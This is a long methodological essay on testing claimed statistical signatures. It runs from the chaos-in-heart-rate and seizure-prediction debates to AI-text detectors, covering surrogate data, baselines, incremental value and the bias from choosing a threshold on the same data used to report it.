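| Variation the squared-term model predicts | 100% | 49% | 25% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

With 800 values, about the number of heartbeats in 12 minutes, the squared term remains significant at the 1% level until the noise reaches roughly 220% of the signal's power. With 200 values from the same system, the limit is about 110%, so noise limits can be compared only between series of equal length.

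Poon and his colleagues treated a noise limit above zero as sufficient proof of chaos. They justify this in *A unified theory of chaos linking nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics* (Poon, Li and Wu, 2010) by arguing that linear models describe correlated noise well and also describe ordinary nonlinear oscillations well, especially when the measurements are noisy. If so, only chaos would require a nonlinear model. The argument fails if linear models describe any other kind of system badly.

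Wu and colleagues applied the test to 24-hour recordings, cut into 12-minute segments, from 13 young adults, 16 older adults and 14 patients with heart failure. The young and older groups did not differ significantly in the share of segments with detectable nonlinearity or in the noise limit. Both measures rose at night, and both rose and fell with the fast fluctuations in heart rate that accompany breathing. The patients had fewer nonlinear segments than either healthy group. The older adults and the patients had the same average age, 56, so age doesn't explain the difference between those two groups.

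But in the segments where the test did detect nonlinearity, patients tended to have higher noise limits than healthy people. Wu and colleagues traced this largely to isolated spikes in the intervals, caused by ectopic beats (beats that start outside the heart's normal pacemaker) and the pauses after them. One patient's segment had a noise limit of 134.2%, which fell to zero after the researchers removed the spikes by hand.

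They interpreted the spikes as "transient chaos" in the failing heart. A more ordinary explanation is that a few extreme values are enough to make a linear model fit badly. The spikes may still matter medically, but a missed beat in the recording would also produce one. PhysioNet warns that many analysis methods are extremely sensitive to such outliers, and that up to 2% of the beats in its heart-failure recordings are abnormal. At that rate, a segment of 800 beats would contain 16 abnormal beats.

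### The objection from noisy systems that are not chaotic

In 2009 Freitas, Letellier and Aguirre reported that noise titration could not always distinguish chaos from coloured noise (noise whose successive values are correlated) or other non-chaotic signals. The reply by Poon and colleagues gives the example of a non-chaotic system that replaces x with 2.4 sin(x) at every step. Left alone, it soon alternates between 1.63 and 2.40, or between −1.63 and −2.40, depending on where it starts.

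They then gave the system a random kick on about one step in a hundred. With large enough kicks, it jumped between its two patterns at irregular times, and the noise limit rose above zero. Yet its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart, was −0.65, and the usual criterion for chaos is a positive exponent. Two copies of the system that start slightly apart and receive the same kicks end up together, so the unpredictability came from the kicks.

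Poon and colleagues did not regard this as a false alarm. They proposed a wider definition of chaos that covers any nonlinear system with few variables and long-term unpredictability, whether or not noise causes it. They also showed that a linear system with the same two-step rhythm had a noise limit of zero at every noise level they tried, while a standard estimate of the Lyapunov exponent was wrongly positive at the higher levels. This is a good defence of titration as a test for nonlinearity. But they conceded that no available technique could separate deterministic chaos from noise-induced chaos, especially in data with substantial measurement noise, and they called the exact classification unimportant.

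A modeller can use the result to decide whether to include nonlinear terms. But the result doesn't show that the heart generates its own irregularity, because the wider definition of chaos includes hearts whose irregularity comes from random disturbances.

This kind of system is hard for other methods too. In *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, Toker, Sommer and D’Esposito (2020) combined surrogate tests, noise reduction and a separate chaos test into an automatic procedure. It classified most of their simulated systems almost perfectly, but it recognised a noise-driven sine map as random in only 55 of 100 runs, and in 3 of 100 after they added measurement noise equal to 10% of the signal's standard deviation.

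### Drift as a rival explanation

A series is nonstationary if its statistical properties change over time, as they may in a heart recording that covers sleep, a meal and climbing stairs. Most surrogates spread a recording's properties evenly over its whole length, so a test can reject the null hypothesis because of nonstationarity alone.

Suppose a text has 400 tokens, and the surprisal of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 10 bits. The standard deviation is 1 bit in the first half, a formulaic announcement, and 3 bits in the second, a series of quotations. Because the draws are independent, there is no nonlinear rule to find. A researcher calculates the squared distance of each value from the average and uses its correlation with that of the next value as the test statistic. The correlation will be about 0.16, because large deviations are concentrated in the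 second half. In surrogates made by shuffling the whole text, it will be near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The text is more than three standard deviations from its surrogates, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. If the researcher shuffles the values only within each half, the surrogates also average about 0.16, and the test no longer rejects it.

In *Time-varying surrogate data to assess nonlinearity in nonstationary time series*, Faes and Nollo (2009) developed surrogates for series that drift. To make each one, they fitted an autoregressive model whose coefficients could change over time, then reran it with its prediction errors shuffled. In simulations, standard surrogates sometimes made drifting linear series look nonlinear, and sometimes concealed weak nonlinearity that changed over time. The new surrogates made a correct answer much more likely.

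Faes and Nollo then tested 500-beat recordings of people at rest, after a table had tilted them upright, and while they breathed at a set pace. The two kinds of surrogate gave different results in about a quarter of the recordings. The researchers still found a significant nonlinear contribution in all three conditions, and it was stronger when people breathed 12 times a minute. But the disagreement gave reason to doubt a result from standard surrogates for any single recording.

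The choice of statistic also matters. In *Comparison of Methods for the Assessment of Nonlinearity*, Faes, Gómez-Extremera and colleagues applied three measures with surrogates to recordings of about 300 beats from young people, older people and patients who had had a heart attack. One measure, which estimates how much the past of a series reveals about its present, detected nonlinearity in a large percentage of young people at rest. The other two found it less often in every group. For this reason, the researchers advise caution about physiological interpretations. They also describe how the field moved from looking for chaos to measuring complexity and nonlinearity once it became clear that recordings were too short and noisy to settle whether chaos was present.

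### Fifteen recordings and several answers

PhysioNet supplied 15 recordings for the debate in *Chaos*, each 20 to 24 hours long, in versions with and without outliers. In June 2009 the journal published eight papers and an essay by Leon Glass summarising the debate.

Hu, Gao and Tung (2009), in *Characterizing heart rate variability by scale-dependent Lyapunov exponent*, measured how quickly similar stretches of a recording diverge at different scales. They concluded that the heart rate was mostly random in healthy people, in heart failure and in atrial fibrillation (a disorder that makes the heartbeat erratic), but random in different ways. *Multifractality and heart rate variability* (2009) asked whether there was a better term than chaos. For both healthy people and heart-failure patients, the results of its two methods fit a multifractal signal, one that needs many scaling exponents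 rather than one.

Wessel, Riedl and Kurths (2009), in *Is the normal heart rate “chaotic” due to respiration?*, computed a finite-time growth rate, a practical substitute for the Lyapunov exponent that measures how fast neighbouring states separate. It was positive for all 15 recordings. They called this "consistent with, but not specific for, chaos", since noise also pushes neighbouring states apart. They argued that more statistics from the heart rate alone would not settle whether it is chaotic, and that researchers had to study what drives the heart.

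They therefore recorded heartbeat, blood pressure and breathing together in one healthy person lying down. A model that predicted each heartbeat interval only from earlier intervals explained 77% of the variation. Adding breathing raised this to 88%, and then adding blood pressure raised it to 96%. Much of what had looked unpredictable therefore came from influences that a heart-rate recording leaves out.

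Next they ran the fitted model with perfectly regular artificial breathing. The simulated heart rate became regular too, with a growth rate of −0.002. With the person's real breathing as input, the growth rate was 0.12, close to the 0.16 for the actual heart rate and the 0.14 for the breathing. In this person, the heart's control system mostly passed on irregularity from breathing.

The experiment covers only one relaxed person and leaves open why breathing is irregular. Wu and colleagues attribute the irregularity partly to chaos, based on noise titration. But the experiment tests the cause more directly than any surrogate test, because the researchers changed only the supposed cause in the model. Wu and colleagues had also linked most of the nonlinearity in healthy people to breathing, so the two groups agreed about its source but disagreed about whether to call the heart chaotic.

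Bianco, Scarciglia and colleagues (2024) say in *Heart Rate Variability Series is the Output of a non-Chaotic System* that most of the studies Glass's essay cites were inconclusive, partly because the heartbeat depends on random processes in cells, on breathing and on several interacting feedback loops. They also describe a 2009 model by Zhang and colleagues, in which the random release of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, near the heart's pacemaker produced irregular rhythms that a researcher could mistake for chaos.

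Later analyses have mostly provided evidence against chaos. Toker and colleagues' procedure classified heart rate variability as predominantly random in healthy people and in patients with either disease. The procedure's failures on the noisy sine map don't undermine this result, because there it failed to recognise randomness. Heavy noise could still hide chaos, though. When measurement noise reached 40% of the signal's standard deviation, the procedure identified the Lorenz equations, a well-known chaotic system, as chaotic in only 36 of 100 runs.

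Bianco and colleagues reanalysed the 15 shared recordings with a test in which each heartbeat interval moves a point across a plane, in a direction that turns by a fixed angle at every step. The point stays within bounds if the system is regular and wanders like a random walk if it is chaotic. The test summarises this motion as a number, K, which in theory is 0 for regular systems and 1 for chaotic ones. The researchers corrected K for the noise they estimated in each recording, and no recording came close to their cutoff for chaos, 0.9.

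| Recordings (5 in each group) | Estimated noise level | K for slow fluctuations (0.04–0.15 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.022–0.039 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Heart failure | 0.008–0.012 | 0.01–0.49 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.107–0.181 | 0.40–0.52 |

They concluded that the heart is a regular system disturbed by noise. Their method assumes a fixed rule plus random noise, so it can only classify a system as regular or chaotic. Toker and colleagues would probably count a regular system with noise as random, so the two conclusions are compatible.

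### A marker can work when its explanation fails

The estimated noise level is a good marker in Bianco and colleagues' table. Its values for the three groups do not overlap, although the analysis found no chaos in any group. K also separates all five healthy recordings from all five with atrial fibrillation, even though every K value falls on the non-chaotic side of the cutoff.

Wessel and colleagues had earlier separated all three groups with two linear measures, the share of heart-rate variation that comes from very slow fluctuations and the standard deviation of the one-minute averages. They argue that for medical use, finding a measure suited to the problem matters more than whether the heart rate has a chaotic origin. They still consider chaos theory important for understanding how the heart works.

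Showing that the explanation is wrong doesn't show that the marker is good, either. In the shared recordings, the healthy people were about 30 years old on average and the heart-failure patients about 59, and each group came from a different database. A measure could separate the groups perfectly by responding to age or equipment. According to HRV Lab's *non linear hrv*, researchers have studied many nonlinear measures, but only a few have identified people at higher risk of a bad outcome.

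The results in this dispute rule out much less than their interpreters sometimes assumed.

| Result | What it rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The series is not periodic | A perfect oscillator | Noise, or chaos |
| The series differs from shuffled copies | Independent values | Linear noise with memory, drift, or any nonlinear system |
| The series differs from iterative surrogates | Linear noise with constant properties | Drift, isolated spikes, a nonlinear system disturbed by noise, an irregular outside influence, or chaos |
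| Neighbouring states move apart | A perfectly predictable system whose states stay close | Noise, or chaos |

### What this means for "probabilistic generation"

Claims about text also pair a marker with an explanation. Hadad and colleagues propose both when they describe compressibility as a structural signature of probabilistic generation. Evidence that machine texts compress differently from human ones supports the marker, but it supports the explanation only if competing explanations predict a different result.

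Engineers built language models to choose words using probabilities, so that fact needs no statistical test. Whether it causes the gap between machine and human outputs does need testing, because instruction tuning, the prompt, the subject matter and the formatting could each produce one. The phrase "probabilistic generation" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model draws words at random or only that it computes a probability for every word. Greedy search computes the probabilities but doesn't draw words at random.

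Researchers who study text have an advantage over physiologists because they can change one part of the generator at a time, much as Wessel and colleagues replaced the breathing signal in their model.

| Change to the generator | Prediction if random drawing causes the gap | Prediction if instruction tuning causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use greedy search with the same tuned model | The gap shrinks or disappears | The gap remains |
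| Use the base model with the same sampling rule | The gap remains | The gap shrinks or disappears |

If the gap appears in every condition, the cause may be something the models share, such as computing probabilities one token at a time. It could also be a confound that all the machine texts share, so the comparison also needs matched human texts.

Existing results suggest this experiment is worth doing. The base models in Reinhart and colleagues' corpus used grammatical features at nearly human rates, even though they also choose words from predicted probabilities. Probabilistic generation alone therefore does not explain the difference in style between machine and human text, though the same might not be true of compressibility.

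The same care applies when a surrogate test rejects the null hypothesis more often for human texts than for machine ones. The result might reflect a difference in how people and models compose, but it could also come from drift or from a few spikes, such as a rare surname or a typing error with a surprisal several times the text's average. A researcher can check for drift by shuffling only within sections, and for spikes by repeating the test without the largest surprisals in both groups, as Wu and colleagues did with heartbeats. If a few rare names account for the difference, it is still real in those texts, but prompting the model to include such names might remove it.

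## Comparing the signature with simpler statistics: the seizure-prediction record

Wessel and colleagues separated the three groups of heart recordings with two ordinary linear measures, so that task didn't require a more elaborate statistic. The incremental value of a signature is how much it improves prediction when added to a model that includes simpler statistics. Epilepsy researchers began to test for incremental value after a series of reports around 2000 that nonlinear statistics of the EEG could predict seizures. A few minutes' warning would give people time to get out of the water or off a staircase, or let an implanted device try to stop the seizure.

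Relias Media's *Epileptic Seizures Can be Anticipated by Non-Linear Analysis* summarises one of the first reports, by Martinerie and colleagues in 1998. They used electrodes inside the temporal lobe to record 19 seizures in 11 patients. They turned the current and preceding voltages at the four electrodes nearest the seizure's origin into points in space, much as in delay embedding, and tracked how densely the points clustered. This "correlation density" fell abruptly two to six minutes before 17 of the 19 seizures, which they interpreted as a sign that the brain tissue was leaving its usual state. A commentary published with the summary noted that the method's value would depend on how it responded to harmless abrupt changes, such as falling asleep.

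### The variance explanation

McSharry, Smith and Tarassenko (2002), in *Comparison of predictability of epileptic seizures*, used surrogate data to show that the density could fall before and during a seizure just because the signal's variance had risen.

The four points that illustrated the correlation sum earlier show how this happens. Three of their six pairs were closer together than 3. If every voltage grows by 20%, so do all the distances, and only two pairs remain closer than 3. The signal has the same pattern, only larger. C(r) grows as r to the power D, so magnifying the signal by 1.2 at a fixed r divides the number of close pairs by 1.2^D. With D = 4, the density drops by about half. The dimension doesn't change, because magnification shifts the curve without altering its slope.

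McSharry, Smith and Tarassenko (2003) then asked in *Prediction of epileptic seizures* whether nonlinear methods were relevant to the problem. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, which had also published Martinerie's study.

A nonlinear statistic can in principle detect something that variance misses. *Linear and non-linear methods for automatic seizure detection in scalp electro-encephalogram recordings* (McSharry, He and colleagues, 2002) demonstrated this with an artificial signal that shifted from linear noise to a chaotic rule and back, with both parts adjusted to have the same average and variance. The average, variance, power spectrum and autocorrelation all failed to show the change, but a nonlinear measure tracked it clearly. This measure divided the space of possible states into 100 regions, counted how often the signal visited each one during a normal stretch, and tested whether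 later 20-second windows had a different pattern of visits.

They next tested whether variance and the nonlinear measure could detect seizures, an easier task than predicting them, in scalp recordings of eight seizures. Both detected all eight. The nonlinear measure placed the onset more accurately in three recordings and seemed to raise fewer false alarms, but the recordings were too short to confirm that. McSharry and his co-authors concluded that nobody should advocate a nonlinear statistic that can't outperform variance. They also warned that anyone who tries enough statistics on one database will eventually find one that seems to work.

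### Counting false alarms

Martinerie's study also had no recordings from seizure-free periods in which to count false alarms. *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) listed 14 earlier studies, seven of which, including Martinerie's, had this weakness.

Without that count, nobody can interpret the share of seizures predicted. Suppose a device sounds alarms at random, F times an hour on average, and an alarm counts as correct if a seizure follows within T hours. The chance that at least one alarm sounds in the T hours before a given seizure is 1 − e^(−FT). With one alarm an hour and a window of 50 minutes, random alarms "predict" 57% of seizures. Evenly spaced alarms at the same rate predict 83%, compared with Martinerie's 89% (17 out of 19).

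Maiwald and his co-authors tested three methods on 88 seizures from 21 patients, with at least 24 seizure-free hours from each patient. One was the effective correlation dimension, which Lehnertz and Elger had introduced as a predictor. Its reported performance got worse as researchers tested it on more data.

| Test of the effective correlation dimension | Patients | Seizures | Seizures predicted | False alarms |
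|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnertz and Elger, 1998 | 16 | 16 | 94% | None |
| Lehnertz and colleagues, 2001 | 59 | 95 | 47% | None |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 2004 | 21 | 88 | 13–30% | 1 to 3.6 a day |

The three studies defined a correct prediction differently, so part of the decline may come from stricter rules. In the 2004 comparison, a method based on accumulated energy, essentially a running total of the signal's squared voltages, predicted 18–31% of seizures, no worse than the correlation dimension. The best method, which compared the current EEG with a seizure-free reference period, predicted 21–42%. Maiwald and colleagues judged all three methods insufficient for clinical use. They calculated that for a patient with three seizures a month, 3.6 false alarms a day would make at least 97% of alarms false, even if the device predicted every seizure.

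*On the predictability of epileptic seizures* (2005) compared 30 linear and nonlinear measures on continuous, days-long recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of five patients. The linear measures did at least as well as the nonlinear ones, and many measures that earlier studies had promoted did not reach statistical significance. There was still significant evidence that a pre-seizure state exists. Measures of a single electrode changed 5 to 30 minutes before seizures, though only in an analysis that treated each electrode and seizure separately and used a shifting baseline. Measures of the relation between two electrodes changed at least four hours before seizures.

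In *Inability of Lyapunov exponents to predict epileptic seizures*, Lai, Harrison and colleagues (2003) used a known chaotic system to show that noise and the random fluctuations of short samples can each undermine prediction from Lyapunov exponents.

### Shuffled seizure times

The formula for random alarms assumes that they sound at a constant average rate and independently of one another, which alarms from a real device needn't do. Andrzejak and colleagues (2003), in *Testing the null hypothesis of the nonexistence of a preseizure state*, noted that no seizure-prediction study had tested its performance against a null hypothesis. They proposed a way to do so:

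1. Record when the alarms sound, and count the seizures that follow an alarm within the chosen window.
2. List the intervals between seizures and shuffle them.
3. Lay the shuffled intervals end to end to get artificial seizure times, and leave the alarms where they were.
4. Count the artificial seizures that the same alarms "predict".
5. Repeat the shuffle many times and see how often it matches or beats the real count.

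Suppose a patient has seizures at hours 5, 14, 28 and 48 of a recording, so the intervals are 5, 9, 14 and 20 hours, with the first counted from the start. Alarms sound at hours 4, 13, 27 and 40, and each is correct if a seizure follows within two hours. The alarms predict three of the four seizures. These intervals can be arranged in 24 orders. The order 20, 5, 14, 9, for example, puts the seizures at hours 20, 25, 39 and 48, and the alarms predict none of them. Over all 24 orders, the alarms predict an average of 1.1 seizures, and only the real order gives three. The p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. With three seizures there would be only six orders, and even perfect alarms couldn't give a p-value below 1/6.

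Rejecting this null hypothesis doesn't prove that the alarms predict seizures. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, explain that shuffling seizure times also assumes that the predictor behaves the same way throughout the recording and that seizures don't affect it. But the EEG changes after a seizure, and a device that reacts to this change may score better on the real seizure times than on the shuffled ones without predicting anything. They proposed keeping the real seizure times and randomising the alarms instead, because a researcher can then give the artificial alarms any property of the real ones that is unrelated to prediction. They thought some algorithms might have beaten chance only because nobody had tested them against the right null hypothesis.

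Time of day can have the same effect. If a patient's seizures and a device's alarms both cluster at night, shuffling the intervals between seizures moves some artificial seizures into the day, when there are few alarms. The device then does better on the real seizures than on the artificial ones just by detecting sleep. For texts, the equivalent test keeps the scores and shuffles the labels "human" and "machine". If the machine texts cluster in certain topics, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each topic.

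### Warnings in real time

A 2007 review of the field concluded that the literature did not settle whether any algorithm could predict seizures. According to *Seizure prediction*, by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, the review found fundamental flaws in the methods behind claims of above-chance performance. It also set out guidelines for testing algorithms on long continuous recordings and comparing their performance statistically with chance. No entrant beat chance in two competitions on shared recordings, in 2007 and 2009. The winners of later competitions, which had far more data, reached AUROCs of 0.84 (2014) and 0.81 (2016).

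The first prospective trial, which Cook and colleagues published in 2013, tested an implanted device that showed patients a warning light. Of the 15 people who received it, nine had enough seizures during a first phase for the researchers to develop and assess an algorithm for each person. The algorithms then ran unchanged in real time for four months and beat chance in all nine.

In the two best cases, the device predicted all three of the patient's seizures. The high-warning light was on 31% of the time for one patient and 3% of the time for the other. If seizures occurred independently and were equally likely at any time, a light that was on 31% of the time would precede all three by chance in about 3% of cases, and one that was on 3% of the time would do so in about 1 in 37,000. In six people, the device predicted 54–71% of seizures and was on high warning 15–41% of the time.

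Long recordings from implanted devices also showed that seizures come in cycles, some daily and some lasting many days. *Seizure forecasting*, by Baud, Proix and colleagues, describes growing research on seizure timing that now informs forecasting. These cycles also give researchers a simple new baseline, since an EEG forecast should outperform one based only on the dates and times of past seizures.

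Variance has not proved a reliable warning sign either. Neuroscience News' *Epilepsy* reports that researchers looked for such early warnings in 28 people with up to 70 implanted electrodes each and found no evidence of them. Beating a simple baseline is therefore only a minimum requirement, because the baseline itself may be useless.

Many recent studies of machine learning on the EEG split the recordings into training and test data at random, so a patient's data can be in both. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction*, searched for scalp-EEG studies that tested systems on new patients. They found 21, about 4% of the published work on seizure prediction, and concluded that the problem remains extremely hard. Keeping each patient's recordings together, as grouped splits do with a writer's essays, would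 prevent this leak.

### The counterparts of variance in text and media

Anyone proposing a signature of machine output should ask which simple properties could change its value, as variance changed the correlation density. For text, the simplest candidates are length, mean surprisal, vocabulary and formatting.

| Simple statistic | How it could imitate a more elaborate signature |
|---|---|
| Length | A compression program has fewer earlier phrases to reuse in a short text, so short texts compress less |
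| Mean surprisal | Surprisal can't fall below zero, so texts with a low average also tend to vary less from word to word |
| Vocabulary size | Rare words produce spikes in surprisal, which raise any measure of burstiness |
| Formatting | Headings and lists change where sentences seem to end, which alters the spread of sentence lengths |
| Image resolution and file compression | Strong compression removes fine detail, which changes a fractal exponent |
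| Length, loudness and sampling rate of audio | A low sampling rate cuts off high frequencies, which changes the slope of the power spectrum |

Some of these statistics are strong predictors on their own. The Kazakh classifier reached an AUROC of 0.979 with 23 surface statistics. A new signature with an AUROC of 0.80 on the same passages would be worth using only if it improved that classifier's predictions.

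El Attar and colleagues tested incremental value in reverse by removing groups of features from their classifier. On unseen model families, lexical richness contributed something that the remaining features couldn't replace.

Unlike the rest, formatting differences are something the researcher should remove from the texts before scoring anything. A confound like the line wrapping in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's benchmark would otherwise make the baseline almost perfect and leave no room for the signature to improve on it.

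A signature that adds nothing to mean surprisal may still differ between human and machine texts, just as the correlation density did fall before seizures. But the claim that the signature measures something else, such as the "rhythm" of human writing, fails.

### Measuring what the signature adds

The test compares two models that differ only in whether they include the signature:

1. Choose the baseline statistics and the smallest gain worth having before computing any results.
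2. Divide the texts into groups that share an author, prompt or generator, and hold out one group at a time.
3. On the remaining groups, fit a logistic regression to the baseline statistics. This model multiplies each statistic by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and gives the text a probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of being machine-made.
4. Fit the same model again with the signature added.
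5. Use both models to predict the held-out group, then repeat for every group.
6. Compare the two sets of predictions by log loss and AUROC, and use the variation between groups to estimate the uncertainty of the gain.

Log loss is the average surprisal of the correct labels. If a model gives a text an 80% chance of being machine-made, the loss is 0.32 bits if a machine wrote it and 2.32 bits if a person did. When half the texts are machine-made, a model that always gives 50% has a loss of 1 bit. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the texts, whereas log loss also penalises overconfident predictions. The fall in log loss when the signature is added to the model estimates how many bits of information about origin the signature adds per text.

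A poor baseline can make the signature look more useful than it is. Length may matter a great deal between 100 and 300 words and hardly at all beyond 1,000, which a single weight can't represent. The signature may then seem to add something only because it captures the part of length's effect that the baseline misses. Replacing length with its logarithm, or using a more flexible model for both versions, reduces the problem. Measurement error can mislead in a similar way. If the researcher measures mean surprisal with a weak language model, a signature that comes from a stronger model may seem to add information that a better measurement of the average would already contain.

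Researchers can also test the variance explanation directly. With EEG, they can rescale every window to the same variance before computing the nonlinear statistic. With text, they can rescale each surprisal series to the same average and spread, then check whether the signature still separates the groups.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company says that surprisal varies less within machine texts than within human ones. A researcher collects 150 texts from each of eight generators and pairs each with a human text written for the same prompt, for a total of 2,400 texts. A logistic regression combines length, mean surprisal and vocabulary into one baseline score. Human and machine texts differ on average by 1 standard deviation on the baseline score and by 0.8 standard deviations on the company's signature.

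How much the signature adds depends on how closely it follows the baseline among texts of the same origin. If the scores follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between the baseline (with a gap of a) and the signature (with a gap of b), the best combination of the two has a gap of

√[(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)].

| Model | Gap (standard deviations) | AUROC | Log loss (bits) | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
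|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 0.80 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 6.3% |
| Baseline alone | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 9.2% |
| Both, correlation 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 9.2% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.773 | 0.822 | 10.2% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 1.28 | 0.817 | 0.753 | 14.8% |

The signature has the same AUROC of 0.714 in every case, but the signature adds nothing when its correlation with the baseline is 0.8. At that correlation, a text that scores 1 standard deviation higher on the baseline typically scores 0.8 standard deviations higher on the signature, whether a human or a machine wrote it. This accounts for the signature's entire gap between human and machine texts.

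Suppose the correlation is 0.5. The researcher holds out each generator in turn, along with its paired human texts, and records how much the signature reduces the log loss.

| Generator held out | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (bits per text) | 0.055 | 0.048 | −0.012 | 0.036 | 0.002 | −0.035 | 0.062 | −0.020 |

The average gain is 0.017 bits. For three generators, the signature made the predictions worse, because its weight, estimated from the other seven, didn't suit them. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits across texts, and the researcher treats the 2,400 texts as independent, the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.009 to 0.025, which looks like a small but reliable improvement.

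Grouped resampling gives a different answer. The researcher draws eight generators at random from the eight, allowing repeats, averages their gains, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about −0.007 to 0.041. This range is probably too narrow because there are so few generators, and the usual small-sample formula gives −0.014 to 0.048. The data are therefore compatible with no gain on a new generator. Collecting more texts from the same eight generators would hardly narrow the range.

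Even if the gain of 0.017 bits is real, it raises the share of machine texts caught only from 9.2% to 10.2%. These shares assume a threshold exactly at the 1% point, and choosing the threshold from a sample adds error. With a correlation of 0, the expected gain would have been 0.086 bits. A gain of that size would have been clearly above zero even with only eight generators, if the results had varied between them as much as they do here.

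## Choosing a threshold without reusing the data

Choosing a threshold on the same sample used to report error rates can also introduce a bias, making the detector look better than it is. This is a form of circular selection, which means choosing a threshold, feature or subset with the same data used to report its performance.

### Finding effects in random numbers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in about 100,000 small blocks of the brain, called voxels, so neuroscientists usually select some voxels before analysing them closely. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how this selection can create results. They scanned people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They then tested whether a classifier could use activity in one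 brain region to identify the object's category and which judgement the person was making.

In one brain-imaging study, researchers kept every voxel that differed between at least one pair of conditions at p < 0.001, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs of the experiment and tested it on the even-numbered runs. They also put random numbers through the same steps.

| Data | Voxels selected with | Accuracy for object category | Accuracy for type of judgement |
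|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | All runs | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Random numbers | All runs | Similar to the scans | Similar to the scans |
| Brain scans | Separate data | About 75% | Chance (50%) |
| Random numbers | Separate data | Chance (50%) | Chance (50%) |

The classifier never trained on the even-numbered runs, but they had already been used to choose the voxels. A voxel containing only noise was more likely to be selected if its random fluctuations favoured the same condition in both halves of the data, and the classifier then picked up that agreement. The same problem arises if a researcher picks the ten best of several hundred text features using the whole corpus and then splits it into training and test sets.

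Circular selection can also distort a real effect. In a second experiment, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by finding voxels that were more active in A than in D, then compared A with B in those voxels. The comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected. Some voxels at the edge of the region were selected because noise had raised their activity in A.

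Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and 20 more gave too little detail to judge. The distortion may often have been small, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results", and that effect makes circular analyses more likely to be published.

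Training a classifier is an extreme kind of selection, because the classifier gives every feature its own weight. A linear classifier with as many features as texts can almost always separate the texts perfectly, even when the labels are random. With the 284 features that El Attar and colleagues used, perfect accuracy on 284 training texts would therefore not be evidence that the features distinguish machine texts from human ones, so the classifier has to be tested on other texts.

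### Why the best cutoff looks too good

A common way to choose a cutoff is to pick the one with the highest Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) notes that clinicians often use this cutoff to screen patients.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, used simulation to measure the bias from choosing a cutoff on the same data used to evaluate it. They simulated a test whose true sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) were both 84%. When they chose the best cutoff from each simulated study's own data, both appeared to be about 90% with 40 subjects and about 86% with 200. A text detector that mislabels 16% of human texts would therefore seem to mislabel about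 10% in a study of 40 texts if its threshold were chosen the same way.

In the ten texts used earlier to illustrate the false positive rate, cutoffs of 70, 50 and 35 all gave a Youden index of 0.6. If the human text that scored 66 had scored 54 instead, a cutoff of 55 would have caught four of the five machine texts without mislabelling any human ones, for an index of 0.8. One text can change a cutoff's measured performance this much in a small sample, so some cutoffs by chance look better than they are. Choosing the cutoff with the best result tends to select one of these.

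The cutoff chosen this way is also usually a little off the true best one. On new subjects, it would average slightly below 84%, so the drop from the reported 90% is more than six points.

### What a worthless score can achieve

The bias is easiest to calculate for a score unrelated to who wrote a text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts correctly labelled and the share of human texts correctly labelled. It equals ½ + J/2, where J is the Youden index. An unrelated score has a true J of 0 at every cutoff, so its true balanced accuracy is always 50%.

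Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, explains that the largest Youden index over all cutoffs is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups. Statisticians know exactly how this statistic behaves when the groups don't differ. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, describe the calculation as a walk through the texts from the highest score to the lowest, with a step up for each machine text and a step down for each human one. With n texts of each kind, the walk ends at its starting height, and its greatest height divided by n is the largest Youden index.

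With two human texts (H) and two machine texts (M), there are six possible orders, all equally likely for a worthless score.

| Order, highest score first | MMHH | MHMH | MHHM | HMMH | HMHM | HHMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Youden index | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average Youden index is 0.42, so the worthless score appears to have a balanced accuracy of 71%. For larger samples, the walk reaches height r with probability (2n choose n − r) divided by (2n choose n). Summing these probabilities over r from 1 to n and dividing by n gives the average index.

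| Texts in each group | Balanced accuracy, direction fixed beforehand | Balanced accuracy, direction chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.7% | 62.6% |
| 100 | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| 1,000 | 51.4% | 51.9% |

The second column of results is higher because the researcher may also decide, after seeing the scores, whether high values indicate a machine or a person. For 20 texts, the standard large-sample formulas give slightly higher figures, 60% and 64%. These are all averages, and single results vary widely. With 20 texts in each group and the direction chosen afterward, about one in three worthless scores reaches 65% or more, and about one in twelve reaches 70%.

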